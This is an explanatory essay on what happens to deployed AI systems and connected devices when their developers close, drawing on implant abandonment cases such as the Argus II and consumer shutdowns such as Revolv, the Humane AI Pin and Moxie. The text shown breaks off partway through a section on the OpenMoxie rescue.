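# Safety obligations for deployed AI systems that outlive the company that built them

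## What a deployed AI system still needs from its developer

After an AI system is deployed, the company that built it usually continues to fix its software, monitor it for faults, maintain a way to switch it off and keep the files that explain how it works. If that company closes, sells the product or drops it, the system may stop working or keep running with nobody maintaining it. Lawmakers, regulators and customers can impose duties to ensure that somebody continues this work. Makers and regulators of implants, aircraft and internet registries have long faced versions of this problem. It is fairly new for AI, and *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that AI governance still concentrates on development and deployment and treats withdrawal as a technical shutdown.

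The *developer* is the company that builds an AI system and supplies it under its own name. The EU's AI Act calls this company the "provider" (European Commission, *Article 3*). The *deployer* is the organization that uses the system under its own authority, such as a hospital or a delivery platform. The *user* is the person who deals with the system directly, at work or at home. Someone who uses an AI system privately is not a deployer under the Act. One company can fill more than one role. Many products also contain a model that a different company trained, so a hospital may be affected by the closure of a firm it has no contract with.

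*Exit* means any event after which a developer no longer supports a system. An *orphaned system* is one that is still in use although nobody is both responsible for it and able to do the developer's continuing work. A system is therefore orphaned if the only engineers who understand it have no duty to help, or if its legal owner has no engineers.

In an invented example, a company has built 2,000 delivery robots that operate on public pavements. Its staff supervise them remotely over the mobile network and take control when a robot meets roadworks or a crowd. The robots have three years of useful life left. The scale is realistic, since Serve Robotics (2026), an American maker, reported 2,000 robots in 20 cities at the end of 2025. The developer and deployer can also be separate firms. Deliveroo, for example, plans to use robots from another company, Coco, in five British locations (Young,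 2026, *Deliveroo to roll out delivery robots in five UK locations*). Living Streets, a charity that wants councils to halt the roll-outs, says on its campaign page, *My pavements are not for sale*, that the UK has no national framework for such robots.

### The four continuing functions

The developer's most familiar job is to issue *updates*. Suppose a researcher finds that a malformed radio message can crash the software in the robots' modems. The company's engineers can write a fix, sign it with a private cryptographic key so that the robots accept it as genuine, and send it to all 2,000 machines overnight, but if the company no longer exists, the flaw remains.

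Machines also keep contacting the address that used to supply their updates. The security firm watchTowr took over about 150 abandoned storage addresses on Amazon's cloud, which received more than 8 million requests in two months, some of them for software updates, according to The Record's *Researchers warn of risks tied to abandoned cloud storage buckets*. The requests came from government bodies, banks and cybersecurity firms. Amazon replied that its service had worked as expected and that customers had deleted storage that other software still referenced. One machine can send many requests, and watchTowr sent no files back, so nobody knows how many machines would have installed a malicious file. A machine that checks for the developer's signature would have rejected it. But the same check also blocks updates from anyone who tries to maintain the system after the developer is gone and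 doesn't have the signing key, so the most secure update mechanism is also the hardest to revive.

*Monitoring* depends on seeing many machines at once. A deployer in Leeds may log a single near miss with a stroller and think little of it. Staff at the developer, who can see eleven such events in four cities since the last software release, have good reason to suspect the release. The AI Act calls this work post-market monitoring, which the European Commission page defines as activities that providers carry out. If the provider shuts down, a deployer can still monitor its own robots, but it loses the provider's view of incidents across all deployments.

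For the robots, the *ability to stop* the system is a command from the control room that halts one robot or the whole fleet, for instance after an injury whose cause nobody yet understands. A robot that halts across a curb ramp blocks a wheelchair user until somebody moves it, so the supervisors also need a way to bring it to a *safe state*, in which its inactivity does no harm. Living Streets reports that four in five Britons say delivery robots could cause problems for blind and disabled pedestrians, and an unattended fleet would presumably worry them more.

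*Records and know-how* cover the logs, design documents, training data and signing keys, and what the engineers remember about why they built the system as they did. After a collision, an investigator needs the robot's log, the software version it was running, and usually a person who can interpret both.

People may still need an AI system's records after the system is withdrawn. Frimpong describes an algorithm the Dutch tax authority used from 2013 to 2019 to flag childcare benefit claims for possible fraud. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. In 2021, after the algorithm was out of use, fewer than half of the recognized victims had received redress. The authority still existed and the Dutch state could pay, so the case is not direct evidence about defunct developers, but redress seems unlikely to go faster when the organization that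 held the files has dissolved. Frimpong proposes that organizations freeze the record of a system's decisions before they withdraw it, and name someone who stays accountable afterward.

### Where the system runs

How much of this work disappears on exit depends largely on whose machines the system runs on and who pays for them.

Some developers host the model themselves and sell access to it, either as a chatbot or through an interface that other companies build on. Deployers and users then have little more than a login, and the system stops working when the developer shuts down the servers. Most companion chatbots, which people treat as friends or partners, work this way. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes their infrastructure and software support as potential single points of failure, and finds few expectations or requirements that companies plan for continuity when they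 end such a product.

When a developer's servers shut down, the owner of a device that relies on them keeps the hardware but loses the functions that ran on the servers. The delivery robots are an example. Depending on how they were designed, they might halt where they are when they lose contact, or finish the delivery using their onboard software and then wait for instructions that never come. *I don't Want You to Die* (2025) reports that participants in a study of Moxie, a companion robot for children, most often suggested a final "legacy" update that would make the robot independent of its maker.

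A system on the customer's own machines *runs on*, meaning that it keeps working unattended. A hospital that has installed an image-reading model on its own computers can use it the day after the developer closes exactly as it did the day before. Nothing prompts anyone to ask whether it is still sound. (If the software must check a license with the developer's server each time it starts, the hospital really has a server-dependent product, and may learn this only on exit.)

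An agent with its own accounts and credentials is harder to classify. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines AI agents as software "capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments" and ranks them by how much control people have ceded. In a multi-step agent, people decide which functions exist, while the model decides which of them to use, when and how, and whether to continue. Mitchell and colleagues think nobody should build agents at the highest level, where the model also writes and runs new code.

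An AI agent that orders stock and answers suppliers' emails can keep running after its developer goes out of business, as long as it can reach a model, its logins work and someone pays for it. If the developer pays for the model, the agent will probably stop within weeks. If the deployer pays, it can run indefinitely, perhaps under credentials that the developer's staff set up and that only they could list.

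### What lapses, and when

When a developer goes out of business, the services its AI system depends on rarely all stop at once. They lapse as bills go unpaid and registrations expire, on schedules that suppliers set without regard to what the servers were doing.

If a developer stops paying AWS, Amazon's cloud business, for its servers, AWS suspends the account and allows 30 days to have it reinstated. AWS then closes the account, and 60 days later makes the closure permanent and deletes the content. Domains registered through the account can be lost sooner. After closure, AWS sends daily warnings for up to five days, suspends the domain, and then either deletes it within 30 days or releases it to its registrar. Pinecone, which provides a database service, allows only 30 days between deactivation and permanent deletion, according to its page *Account deactivation for non-payment*. An administrator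 who needs six weeks to work out what the company's AI system depended on might therefore recover the servers but not the database.

A TLS certificate is a file that a server uses to prove to a connecting device that it is the true holder of a web address. The device should normally refuse the connection if the certificate has expired. In the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), certificate issuers and browser makers agreed to cut the maximum life of public certificates from 398 days to 47. According to DigiCert, one of the issuers, the limit has been 200 days since March 15, 2026, and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in 2029.

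The reasoning behind the cut is sound, because a shorter lifetime limits the harm when a certificate no longer matches the facts. But it also gives an orphaned device less time before a certificate it relies on expires. If a company renews each certificate on its last day and exits at a random point in the cycle, the chance that a given certificate expires within 30 days of exit is 30/200, or 15%, with 200-day certificates and 30/47, or about 64%, with 47-day certificates. Both figures fall to roughly zero if the company always renews a month early, and automatic renewal can continue for as long as the server runs. The limit does not apply to private certificates that a maker issues for its own devices.

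A domain name can outlast the company that registered it, because registrations typically last one to ten years. When a registration expires, the registrar may offer a renewal period of up to 45 days, and the old holder has 30 days to redeem a deleted name, according to *Part V*, a guide from ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system. After that, anyone may register it. The new owner can also obtain a valid certificate, since a basic certificate shows only who controls the address now. A device that checks only the address and the certificate will then connect to the new owner's server.

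Logins have the same weakness. Dylan Ayrey of Truffle Security found that whoever buys a failed startup's domain can recreate its employees' email addresses and use Google's sign-in service to enter their old accounts at services such as Slack, Zoom and ChatGPT. He found more than 100,000 such domains on sale and estimated that about 10 million accounts were at risk, according to SecurityWeek's *Google OAuth Flaw Leads to Account Takeover When Domain Ownership Changes*. Google answered that companies should shut their accounts properly when they close, and that other services should recognize users by a permanent identifier that Google supplies instead of by email address. Ayrey considers the identifier unreliable, which Google disputes. Either way, protection depends on careful work by the closing company's staff or by every service it used, and a company that closes in a hurry is likely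 to miss the accounts its AI agents use.

The table shows what happens if the developer closes abruptly without a buyer, nobody pays its bills after its last day, its suppliers suspend service within the month, and the deployer takes no special steps.

| Arrangement | Function | Day of exit | After a month | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Updates | No new ones | None | No service left to update |
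| Hosted model | Monitoring | Logs still collect, unread | Ends with the suspension | None |
| Hosted model | Stopping | Needs someone with access to the servers | Unpaid cloud bill has stopped it | Nothing to stop, unless a copy of the model survives |
| Hosted model | Records and know-how | Files intact, staff leaving | Files out of reach in the suspended account | Gone, unless someone made copies |
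| Server-dependent device | Updates | Old ones still download | Update server offline | Flaws unpatched; a lapsed domain may have a new owner |
| Server-dependent device | Monitoring | Alerts arrive, nobody reads them | Alerts reach no one | None, while streets and rules have changed |
| Server-dependent device | Stopping | Works only while staff remain | Remote command lost; switch on the device only | Switch on the device only, if people know where it is |
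| Server-dependent device | Records and know-how | Files intact, staff leaving | Files out of reach; some certificates expired | Files gone, perhaps with the signing key |
| Customer's machines | Updates | No new ones; system runs on | None; system runs on | Flaws unpatched; surrounding software has changed |
| Customer's machines | Monitoring | Customer's own only | Customer's own only | Customer's own, though its patients or uses may have changed |
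| Customer's machines | Stopping | Customer can switch it off | Same | Same, but the work may now depend on it |
| Customer's machines | Records and know-how | Customer has manuals, developer has the rest | Developer's share out of reach | Developer's share gone |
| Agent with accounts | Updates | No new ones; tasks continue | Stops if the developer paid for the model | If still running, it meets services whose interfaces and terms have changed |
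| Agent with accounts | Monitoring | Logs unread | Only the outside services see its activity | Same |
| Agent with accounts | Stopping | Anyone with an administrator's login can revoke access | Fewer people still have that login | Buyer of a lapsed domain may be able to enter the accounts |
| Agent with accounts | Records and know-how | List of accounts exists, if anyone kept one | List out of reach | No one may know which accounts remain |

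The deadline for rescuing the system falls between the last two columns. At AWS, it comes about 90 days after suspension, when AWS deletes the content. The robots would then have about two years and nine months of useful life left.

### Kinds of exit

On November 9, 2026, the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, warned of risks to financial stability if returns on AI investment disappoint or arrive late, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and reported that doubts about future AI earnings had contributed to volatile asset prices. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) cites the Bank's estimate that the largest cloud companies' AI-related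 bond issues will more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion. A startup that pays for its servers with investors' money would probably be less able than these large borrowers to cope if funding tightens. The Bank also found that AI investment had supported global growth and that the UK financial system had been resilient. Its warning concerns the system as a whole and gives no grounds for predicting that any particular developer will fail.

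Sudden closure is only one way a company can exit, and each way affects the *legal person* differently. The legal person is the company as an entity that can own property, owe duties and be taken to court over them. The details vary by country, but the broad pattern is common.

When a company discontinues a product but stays in business, it still owes whatever it owed before, so any dispute is about whether it had promised continuing support. Withdrawal from one country's market is similar, except that customers there may have to pursue a company abroad.

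If a buyer acquires the developer's shares, the developer remains the same legal person and keeps its duties under new owners. If the buyer acquires only assets, such as the code and the robots, the duties generally stay with the seller unless a contract or statute transfers them. The seller may by then have no engineers and little reason to stay in business, which could leave a deployer relying on a buyer that is able to patch its robots but not obliged to.

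In a reorganization, the company usually continues to exist under a court's protection while it renegotiates its debts and drops some contracts, possibly including the ones that promised support. In a liquidation, the company also continues to exist for a time, but an outside official takes charge and turns the insolvent company's property, called the *estate*, into money for its creditors. Dissolution ends the company's legal existence. No one is then left to perform the duties that nobody else has taken on, although some countries let a court restore a dissolved company to the register.

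If the robot company merely discontinued its service, a city council with robots blocking its pavements could pursue a solvent firm. In a liquidation, the council could write to the official in charge, who would have 2,000 robots to sell and quite possibly no one in the control room. After dissolution, any uncollected robots would still be where they stopped, and the council would have no one to write to.

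## What counts as abandonment, and the evidence from implants

*Abandonment* is a failure to give users of a system the support that somebody owed them. (In bankruptcy law, the word instead means an official's power to give up an insolvent company's property.) Whether a developer's exit from the market counts as abandonment therefore depends on what the developer owed. A developer can leave without wronging anyone, for instance if every customer has moved to another product by its last day. Doctors, ethicists and patients have argued in detail about what developers of electronic implants owe their users.

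### The Argus II

Second Sight, a Californian company, made the Argus II for people blinded by retinitis pigmentosa, a genetic disease. A camera on a pair of glasses sent video to a processing unit, which reduced it to a pattern of 60 pixels. A transmitter on the glasses then sent the pattern wirelessly to electrodes on the retina, and the user saw rough patches of light and dark. In Science Friday's *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark* (2022), Terry Byland, who has an implant in each eye, said this vision helped him stay inside a crosswalk. The broadcast also featured Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris, who had investigated the company for *IEEE Spectrum*.

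European regulators approved the device in 2011. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) followed in 2013 under an exemption for rare diseases, which requires proof of safety but only a probable benefit. *Brain-computer interface commercialization* (Powell and Zhou, 2026) reports that Second Sight hoped to reach 2,000 patients within five years. After nearly a decade, it had reached just over 350. Those patients had brought in about $32 million, while the company had received almost $300 million in investment and grants.

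In July 2019 Second Sight wrote to users that it would stop making the Argus II. It was already testing Orion, an implant that sits on the brain. In the letter, the company promised that the level of support would not change and a full team of specialists would stay on, and said it had secured future supplies. Eight months later it ran out of money. It announced that it was laying off more than 80 of its 108 employees ahead of an "orderly wind-down", as Fierce Biotech's *Fantastic technology and a lousy company* recounts, and sold its laboratory equipment, laptops and shelves.

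The company did not tell the users. Ross Doerr, who had received his implant in 2019 and was expecting a software upgrade, heard rumors and phoned his vision therapist. She told him that she and her colleagues had just lost their jobs and that the upgrade was not coming.

Users could replace a broken camera or processing unit only while spare parts lasted. When one man's processing unit shattered in November 2020, he had to crowdsource a refurbished one. Second Sight later said it had a limited stock of external parts and offered "virtual support" to physicians, but it wrote to users about the parts only after the reporters started asking questions. Doctors also had nobody at the company to consult. When Doerr's doctor wanted to check for a brain tumor, Doerr could not find out whether an MRI scan was safe for him. He would have had the same problem even if his implant had been working perfectly.

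The case is easy to overstate. The Science Friday page opens with the story of Barbara Campbell, whose implant stopped working in a New York subway station, but that happened in 2013, six years before the phase-out. Surgeons can remove the part on the retina but nobody can repair it. In 2020, users lost the prospect of upgrades, a reliable supply of external parts and expert advice. Some of the 350 had already had their implants removed, and Harris did not know how many people still had one.

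Second Sight also recovered from near-bankruptcy within months and resumed its Orion studies in 2020, so the company that had promised continued support in 2019 still existed to provide it.

Second Sight's first merger deal failed in 2021, according to Medical Design Sourcing's *What happens when bionic eye implants suddenly go dark?*. In February 2022 the company announced another, with Nano Precision Medical, which makes drug-delivery implants. Adam Mendelsohn, who was to lead the combined company, said it would try to do right by existing users but that Second Sight's past was "simply not relevant to the new future". Powell and Zhou date the merger to 2023, although it may have closed in 2022. The exact date matters little for Argus II users, because most of their support had ended in 2020. The vision business is now called Cortigent and is developing Orion.

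### When the device comes out

NeuroVista, which was developing a brain implant that predicted epileptic seizures, became insolvent in August 2013. Doctors removed the implant of one trial participant, known in the literature as Patient R, although she had come to rely on it and wanted to keep it. *Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) reports that she described losing a part of herself that nothing could replace. Second Sight's users, by contrast, kept their devices but had no support for them.

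Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, reviewed 100 publications on removing such implants. They describe a participant in a seizure-prediction trial, apparently the same woman, who suffered confusion, disorientation and anxiety afterward. They warn that nearly all the studies reporting psychological harm lacked a thorough psychological assessment before implantation, so it is unknown how common such reactions are.

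People can lose an implant's benefits without any company failing. Hansson (2021), in *The ethics of explantation*, describes a trial of deep brain stimulation, delivered through implanted electrodes, for depression that had resisted other treatment. Participants who improved could keep the therapy only if they paid for it or found a donor. The project covered only removal or a rechargeable battery. Hansson also describes the Dobelle project, which ran from about 1975 to 2005 and gave blind people electrodes on the visual cortex. Some had paid up to $200,000 to take part, and those who had learned to navigate with the device felt a profound loss when it failed or the study ended.

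### The consensus definition

*Definition of Implanted Neurological Device Abandonment* (Okun, Marjenin and colleagues, 2024) followed a Royal Society meeting in September 2023. Only seven of the 734 articles the team found in a medical database dealt with abandonment, so the definition rests largely on the judgment of the paper's eleven authors. They included two people with implants, three neuroethicists and a neurosurgeon who had founded a device company, but nobody from an insurer. The paper lists four failures, any one of which can amount to abandonment.

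The first test concerns consent. The people responsible for an implant must tell the patient what plans exist for medical, technical and financial support during and after a trial, or that there are none. A company can therefore fail this test on the day of surgery even if the device works perfectly, and a company with no plan can pass by telling the patient so.

Under the second criterion, abandonment is a failure to "fulfill reasonable responsibility" for support before the end of the device's labeled lifetime. This criterion is the closest to the ordinary meaning of abandonment, and it fits what Second Sight did in 2020 to anyone whose device was still within its labeled lifetime. But the group does not say who bears the responsibility or how much responsibility is reasonable.

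The third is a failure to meet an immediate need, such as treatment for an infection or reprogramming of the device, when neglect could endanger the patient or make the device less effective. There is no time limit. Doerr's unanswered question about the MRI scan probably belongs here.

Under the fourth criterion, a failed trial counts as abandonment only if the consent process left out continued access to the device or an equally good alternative, and the people running the trial made no reasonable effort to maintain access and support for those who benefit. The first criterion already covers most such failures of consent, so the fourth adds few cases.

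Byland's position in 2022 is a hard test because his implants worked but nobody could repair them. He had no immediate need, since nothing had gone wrong yet. The answer under the second criterion depends on the lifetime printed on the label. He received one implant in 2004 and the other in 2015, so Second Sight could have abandoned him in one eye but not the other, which is odd because his need was the same in both. The criterion also gives makers a reason to print a short lifetime. The nearest equivalent for AI products is the *support period*, the time during which a maker must supply, or has promised to supply, security updates, and makers can be tempted to shorten that too.

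Okun and colleagues say that ending a failed trial is not abandonment if the researchers warned participants that it might stop, tell them when it does and direct them to other treatment. The depression trial that Hansson describes is harder to judge, because the treatment had worked for some participants. If they knew the terms from the start, the researchers met the first criterion and probably the fourth. Whether they met the second depends on whether "reasonable responsibility" includes paying, and people disagree about that.

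Suppose, finally, that Second Sight had told every patient before surgery that it might close and leave them without parts or advice. The warning would satisfy the first criterion. It would plausibly also lower what counts as reasonable support under the second, since a patient who dislikes the risk can refuse the operation. It would not help with immediate needs, because a scan is no safer for a patient who knew in advance that nobody would be there to give advice. A warning after the operation is worth much less, and the letter of July 2019, which went to people who already had the implant, offered reassurance rather than a warning.

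The definition has no legal force. The review *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* finds that work on consent and abandonment gives reason to plan ahead for support, removal and costs, but does not "establish a universal legal rule".

### Does implanting a device create a lasting duty?

The medical ethicist Joseph Fins has proposed a principle of non-abandonment. In a passage that Hansson quotes, Fins holds that once a trial participant has an implant, the investigators and sponsors take on "a clinical responsibility to provide on-going care" and must also pay for it. Spelled out, the case for this has four premises:

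1. A person whose implant works comes to depend on it, and on specialists and parts that few others can supply.
2. No substitute works as well, so losing support does serious harm.
3. The people who ran the trial knowingly created this dependence and gained from it, above all in data.
4. Whoever knowingly creates such a dependence and gains from it must go on meeting it.

The first premise is the safest, since programming a brain stimulator takes a specialist and many patients live far from one. The second applies much more strongly to some patients than to others. Vooijs and colleagues cite reports of a few Parkinson's patients who came close to death after surgeons removed their stimulators, while some Argus II users had never gained the vision they hoped for. The third fits trials better than ordinary sales, although Hansson thinks the principle applies to other implants too. Argus II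 users fall somewhere between the two, because their device was an approved product, but it was approved on the basis of probable benefit and promoted with the prospect of upgrades.

The fourth premise is the contested one, and one objection to it is that participants agreed to the terms. Lázaro-Muñoz, Pham and colleagues examined that agreement in *Post-trial access in implanted neural device research*. They interviewed 23 researchers and 21 participants in American trials of adaptive deep brain stimulation, in which the implant adjusts itself to the brain activity it records. The consent process covered what would happen after the trial. Yet within weeks of giving consent, eight of the 21 participants did not recall discussing this, and five gave unclear answers. Six months after surgery, seven still did not recall it. One researcher said that participants get upset later, when the battery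 dies and they face a $20,000 bill.

Participants who forget a term they agreed to are still bound by it. One participant said that patients should sort out the costs themselves, because "that's what we agreed to". But the interviews weaken the claim that participants weighed the risk and accepted it. Lázaro-Muñoz and colleagues suspect that people worn out by years of failed treatment focus more on the hope of benefit than on what comes afterward.

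Zhao and Lin argue that consent to the later removal of such a device should not be final once a person has come to depend on it and experiences it as part of themselves, because nobody can know in advance what living with it is like. They don't call the original consent invalid. Their argument is stronger against forced removal than for lifelong maintenance, since a patient's right to refuse an operation does not oblige anyone to maintain the device, for example by supplying batteries.

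No participant in the interview study said that people should have to give up the device. Before surgery, 14 of the 21 participants said insurers should pay for continued care and five said manufacturers should. Six months after surgery, eight named insurers and ten named manufacturers. Among the 23 researchers, 13 were worried about current practice and only one saw no need for change. Four described billing specialized visits as ordinary ones to keep down participants' costs, so continued care sometimes depends on clinics finding workarounds.

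These are small numbers from one kind of trial in one country. Lázaro-Muñoz and Okun worked on both the interviews and the consensus definition, so the two publications do not independently support each other.

The other reply concerns cost. Hansson quotes a group of clinicians and ethicists who would excuse researchers from paying for removal if doing so threatened the "sustainability of the research enterprise". He answers that a trial without the money to honor its participants' rights should not take place. Lifelong maintenance could cost far more than one operation. Monash Lens' *Experimental brain implants are on the rise* points out that a sponsor funded by a research grant or venture capital may be unable to pay for it. Among the researchers whom Lázaro-Muñoz and colleagues interviewed, one feared that a cost so hard to estimate would hamper science, while another said that supporting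 the few participants in a small early trial was no burden.

Doerr points out that "lifetime support means the life of the company making the promise", and Second Sight's accounts suggest how serious a problem this can be. The company's revenue was $32 million from about 350 recipients, or roughly $91,000 each. If the 29% gross margin that Powell and Zhou report for 2018 had held in every year, the company would have had about $27,000 per recipient after production costs to pay for research, sales, administration and decades of support.

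The reply about cost is therefore a good reason not to rely on a young company's future income. It is a weaker reason to deny the duty, because a sponsor could set money aside at the time of surgery. That would make trials more expensive, so there would presumably be fewer of them. People whom a canceled trial would have helped also have a stake, and Hansson's answer gives them little weight.

### What carries over to AI systems

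Foulkes, Versalovic and colleagues (2026), in *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Post-Trial Access to Maintenance*, argue for guaranteed support after trials. They also argue that disputes over brain implants are unique, partly because the devices are invasive. If they are right, analogy alone can't justify applying a rule for implants to delivery robots, and the rule would need a separate argument based on the robots themselves.

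Users can depend on an AI system and have no substitute for it even when nothing is implanted. A hospital may have arranged its staffing around an image-reading model, and a disabled person may rely on one assistant to communicate. A user's claim should be stronger the more they depend on the system and the harder it is to replace. A customer who can switch to one of several similar chatbots in an afternoon is owed little beyond notice and a copy of their data. If switching would take a year and the developer encouraged the customer to rely on the system, the customer's position is closer to that of an Argus II user.

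Some products combine both kinds of dependence. For *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants* (2024), van Stuijvenberg, Broekman and colleagues held group discussions with 19 people who work on such devices. One device is a visual implant with AI software that determines how to convert camera footage into points of light. The software runs on a processor that the user carries. Users would need a surgeon for the implant and a software company for the AI. One developer recalled a paralyzed participant in another trial who had to stop using a brain-controlled exoskeleton when the trial ended.

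Switching off an AI service involves no surgery or infection, unlike removing an implant, and the customer can usually install something else later. Arguments based on the patient's body don't apply to AI systems either. Hansson proposes that an implant which does the work of an organ should count as part of the patient, who then has an inalienable right to it, but a council or delivery company has no such claim to a robot.

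AI systems are easier to rescue than implants in that a competent engineer who has the code, signing keys and documentation can maintain software someone else wrote, whereas nobody can repair an electrode array on a retina. But they also pose a harder problem, because a stranded robot blocks people who never bought or used it, while a failed implant mostly harms the person who has it. Okun's definition covers only users. Bystanders agreed to nothing, so the company's obligation to them has to come from the risk it created by putting the machine on the pavement, not from a consent form or a promise of support.

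After the 2010 scandal over PIP breast implants, Hansson writes, doctors found it difficult and sometimes impossible to trace the women affected because no adequate registers existed, and several countries then set them up. If an AI developer closes without leaving a list of its deployers, anyone who later finds a dangerous flaw will have the same difficulty tracing those deployers.

### AI debris

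Frimpong uses the term *AI debris* for a different problem, the institutional, social and technical remnants that keep affecting an organization after it has stopped using an AI system. Abandonment affects people who still use or need the system. A hospital has been abandoned if it still runs a model that the developer promised to update but nobody patches. If the hospital has removed the model and its radiologists can no longer read scans well without it, their loss of skill is debris, even if the developer kept every promise.

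Loss of skill is one of six kinds that Frimpong lists. The others are lost public trust, responsibility that nobody accepts, records that still contain the system's classifications, procedures that still assume its output, and unrepaired harm to particular people.

Two cases of very different quality support the idea. Amazon developed a tool for scoring job applicants between 2014 and 2017 and dropped it because it penalized women. Frimpong acknowledges that any lasting effect on Amazon's hiring is an inference, since no independently verified account describes what happened afterward. Frimpong treats this lack of evidence as a sign of how little remains to study once a system is gone, but it is equally consistent with no lasting effect.

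The Dutch childcare benefits affair, over which the cabinet resigned in January 2021, is much better documented. It provides evidence of three of the six kinds of AI debris: lost trust, unsettled responsibility and unrepaired harm. However, officials wrongly accused the families while the algorithm was in use, so the case mainly shows how slowly a state repairs damage. For lost skills, contaminated records and leftover procedures, Frimpong relies instead on general research into automation and organizations. The concept is plausible and useful for sorting problems, but the paper doesn't establish how common AI debris is.

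Frimpong also proposes a 13-step decommissioning protocol. An organization would freeze the record of decisions, name someone accountable, define in advance what triggers a withdrawal, and review incidents and near misses. It would also check whether the system's labels remain in its databases, assess whether staff can do the work unaided, and give people a way to challenge past decisions. The paper reports no trial of the protocol. Frimpong concedes that few organizations would voluntarily gather evidence against themselves, and expects the protocol to work only if regulators or large customers require it and protect those who disclose problems in good faith.

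Most of the steps also need staff and files, which a closed developer no longer has, so the work falls to the deployer. A hospital can archive the outputs it received and interview its own radiologists, but it cannot reconstruct the model's version history or the developer's incident log unless it obtained copies before the developer closed.

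## What happened when the makers of connected devices and AI products closed

Makers of connected household products have been switching off the servers behind them for at least a decade. Customers complained, so these shutdowns are better documented than most closures of AI companies. Some products stopped working when their makers closed, though former staff, volunteers or a buyer later got a few of them working again. Others kept running without updates, which attracts less attention because nothing visibly breaks.

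### Products that stopped

The Revolv hub was a $299 box that let people control lights, locks and thermostats of different brands from one phone app. Nest Labs bought Revolv in October 2014, stopped selling the hub and kept its cloud service running. In late February 2016, Nest announced in the app and on Revolv's website that the hub would stop working on May 15, but it kept the service running until June 19.

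The law professor Perzanowski writes in *FTC's Revolv investigation* that Revolv had sold the hub with a "lifetime subscription". Nest, which had bought Revolv, at first offered only to deal with complaints case by case, but within a couple of weeks of the bad press it offered full refunds. Ross Doerr complained about the Argus II that lifetime support means the life of the company. Revolv's customers got less than that, since Nest was still in business.

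The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, investigated. Its staff doubted that reasonable buyers would expect the seller to make Revolv's hub unusable, and feared that doing so caused substantial harm that buyers could not avoid (FTC, 2016). The staff still recommended no action, partly because Revolv had sold few hubs and Nest was refunding the purchase price. They added that this was not a finding that Nest had obeyed the law. An insolvent maker can't offer refunds, so the FTC's closing letter is a poor guide to how the agency would treat one.

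The FTC (2016) drew on the case in its advice to businesses. It suggested they ask themselves whether they were selling a device, a service or both, and whether a reasonable buyer would expect the device to keep working if the company disappeared many years later.

The Humane AI Pin, a $699 wearable assistant, shipped in April 2024 to scathing reviews (Fortune, 2025). In February 2025, Humane announced that HP would buy its operating system and patents for $116 million, and that the pins would lose their connection to Humane's servers ten days later, on February 28. Owners lost the voice interactions and AI responses they had bought the pin for. Willison (2025), in *Can I still use my Ai Pin for offline features?*, quotes Humane as saying the pin would still offer "offline features like battery level".

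Consumer Reports' *Should Humane's Asset Sale Orphan an IoT Device?* (2025) repeats a figure The Verge got from a company source, that customers had about 7,000 Humane pins in August 2024. Those who had bought one in the last 90 days could get a refund if they applied by February 27, 2025. Everyone else got nothing, although even the first pins were less than a year old and presumably still under their one-year warranty. Consumer Reports calculates that refunding 8,000 pins would have cost $5.6 million, less than 5% of what HP paid for Humane's assets.

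HP bought only assets, so the duties to owners generally stayed with Humane. Consumer Reports points to exceptions in American law that might still make HP responsible, such as when a buyer continues the seller's product line or when the deal amounts to a merger. The product-line exception looks hard to apply because HP did not continue the pin. The merger exception is better supported, since HP took the operating system and Humane's leaders and left practically nothing behind. But Consumer Reports concedes that buying only assets strengthened HP's legal position, and it wants the law changed so that buyers can't avoid duties to owners this way.

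Moxie was a robot about a foot tall that talked with children to help them practice social skills. *I don't Want You to Die* reports that it reached tens of thousands of American families. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, told customers that it was closing and that their robots would probably stop working within days, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). A lead investor had withdrawn from a funding round at the last minute.

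Embodied told parents in its *Closing FAQs* that it could not offer refunds, that warranties and repairs would end, and that no staff would remain to answer questions. Families who had bought the robot on credit would have to discuss the remaining payments with their lender. If somebody bought the company's assets, Embodied would try to refund purchases from the last 30 days. Its terms of service allowed it to end the service at any time without notice, and it described its warning of the closure as a courtesy. It also supplied a letter to help parents explain the closure to their children.

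Families lost a safety function as well as the ability to talk with Moxie. HotHardware's *AI Robot Maker Pulls The Plug Forcing Children To Deal With Loss* describes KidFilter, software on Embodied's servers that checked each conversation for topics unsuitable for children. The app parents used to manage the robot's settings also depended on those servers. The missing filter would matter only if someone got the robot talking again.

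*Rip Moxie* (Jonas, Tanaka and Su, 2026) examined Embodied's announcements and users' online reactions, and concluded that the emotional and technical work of the shutdown had shifted to parents. The public seems unsure whether Embodied should have had to keep the service going. For *I don't Want You to Die*, 72 Americans watched a four-minute film of distressed children and then answered questions about responsibility. They named the company most often, followed by a mixture of parents, developers, marketers and government. They split almost evenly on whether the service should continue, even though the film presumably pushed them toward saying yes. Opponents mentioned business realities and the risk of unhealthy dependence on a robot.

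A company with strong sales can still close suddenly. Anki, an earlier maker of robots that relied on the company's cloud, had nearly $100 million in revenue in 2017. It later shut down within days of failing to secure new financing, according to IEEE Spectrum.

Nest gave longer notice than Humane or Embodied and was the only one of the three to offer all its customers a refund. It was also the only one that planned to keep selling to the public under its own name. Three cases can't establish a rule, but a company with no cash and no future customers will probably treat its customers worse than a company with both.

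### Products that someone rescued

Embodied had told parents that Moxie's cloud services "cannot be replicated locally". According to OSnews, the company announced soon afterward that a group of its former engineers was working on a program that would do much of what those services did. The program, OpenMoxie, runs on a family's own computer in place of the company's servers.

The rescue depended on those servers staying up for a few more weeks. According to Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release*, each robot first had to download a final update, and the servers would close by January 30 at the latest. This deadline was about seven weeks after the closure announcement, considerably longer than the "days" parents had expected. A robot that was switched off throughout January would have missed the update. The operator of a delivery fleet would face the same problem with any machine that was switched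 off or out of range in the developer's last weeks.

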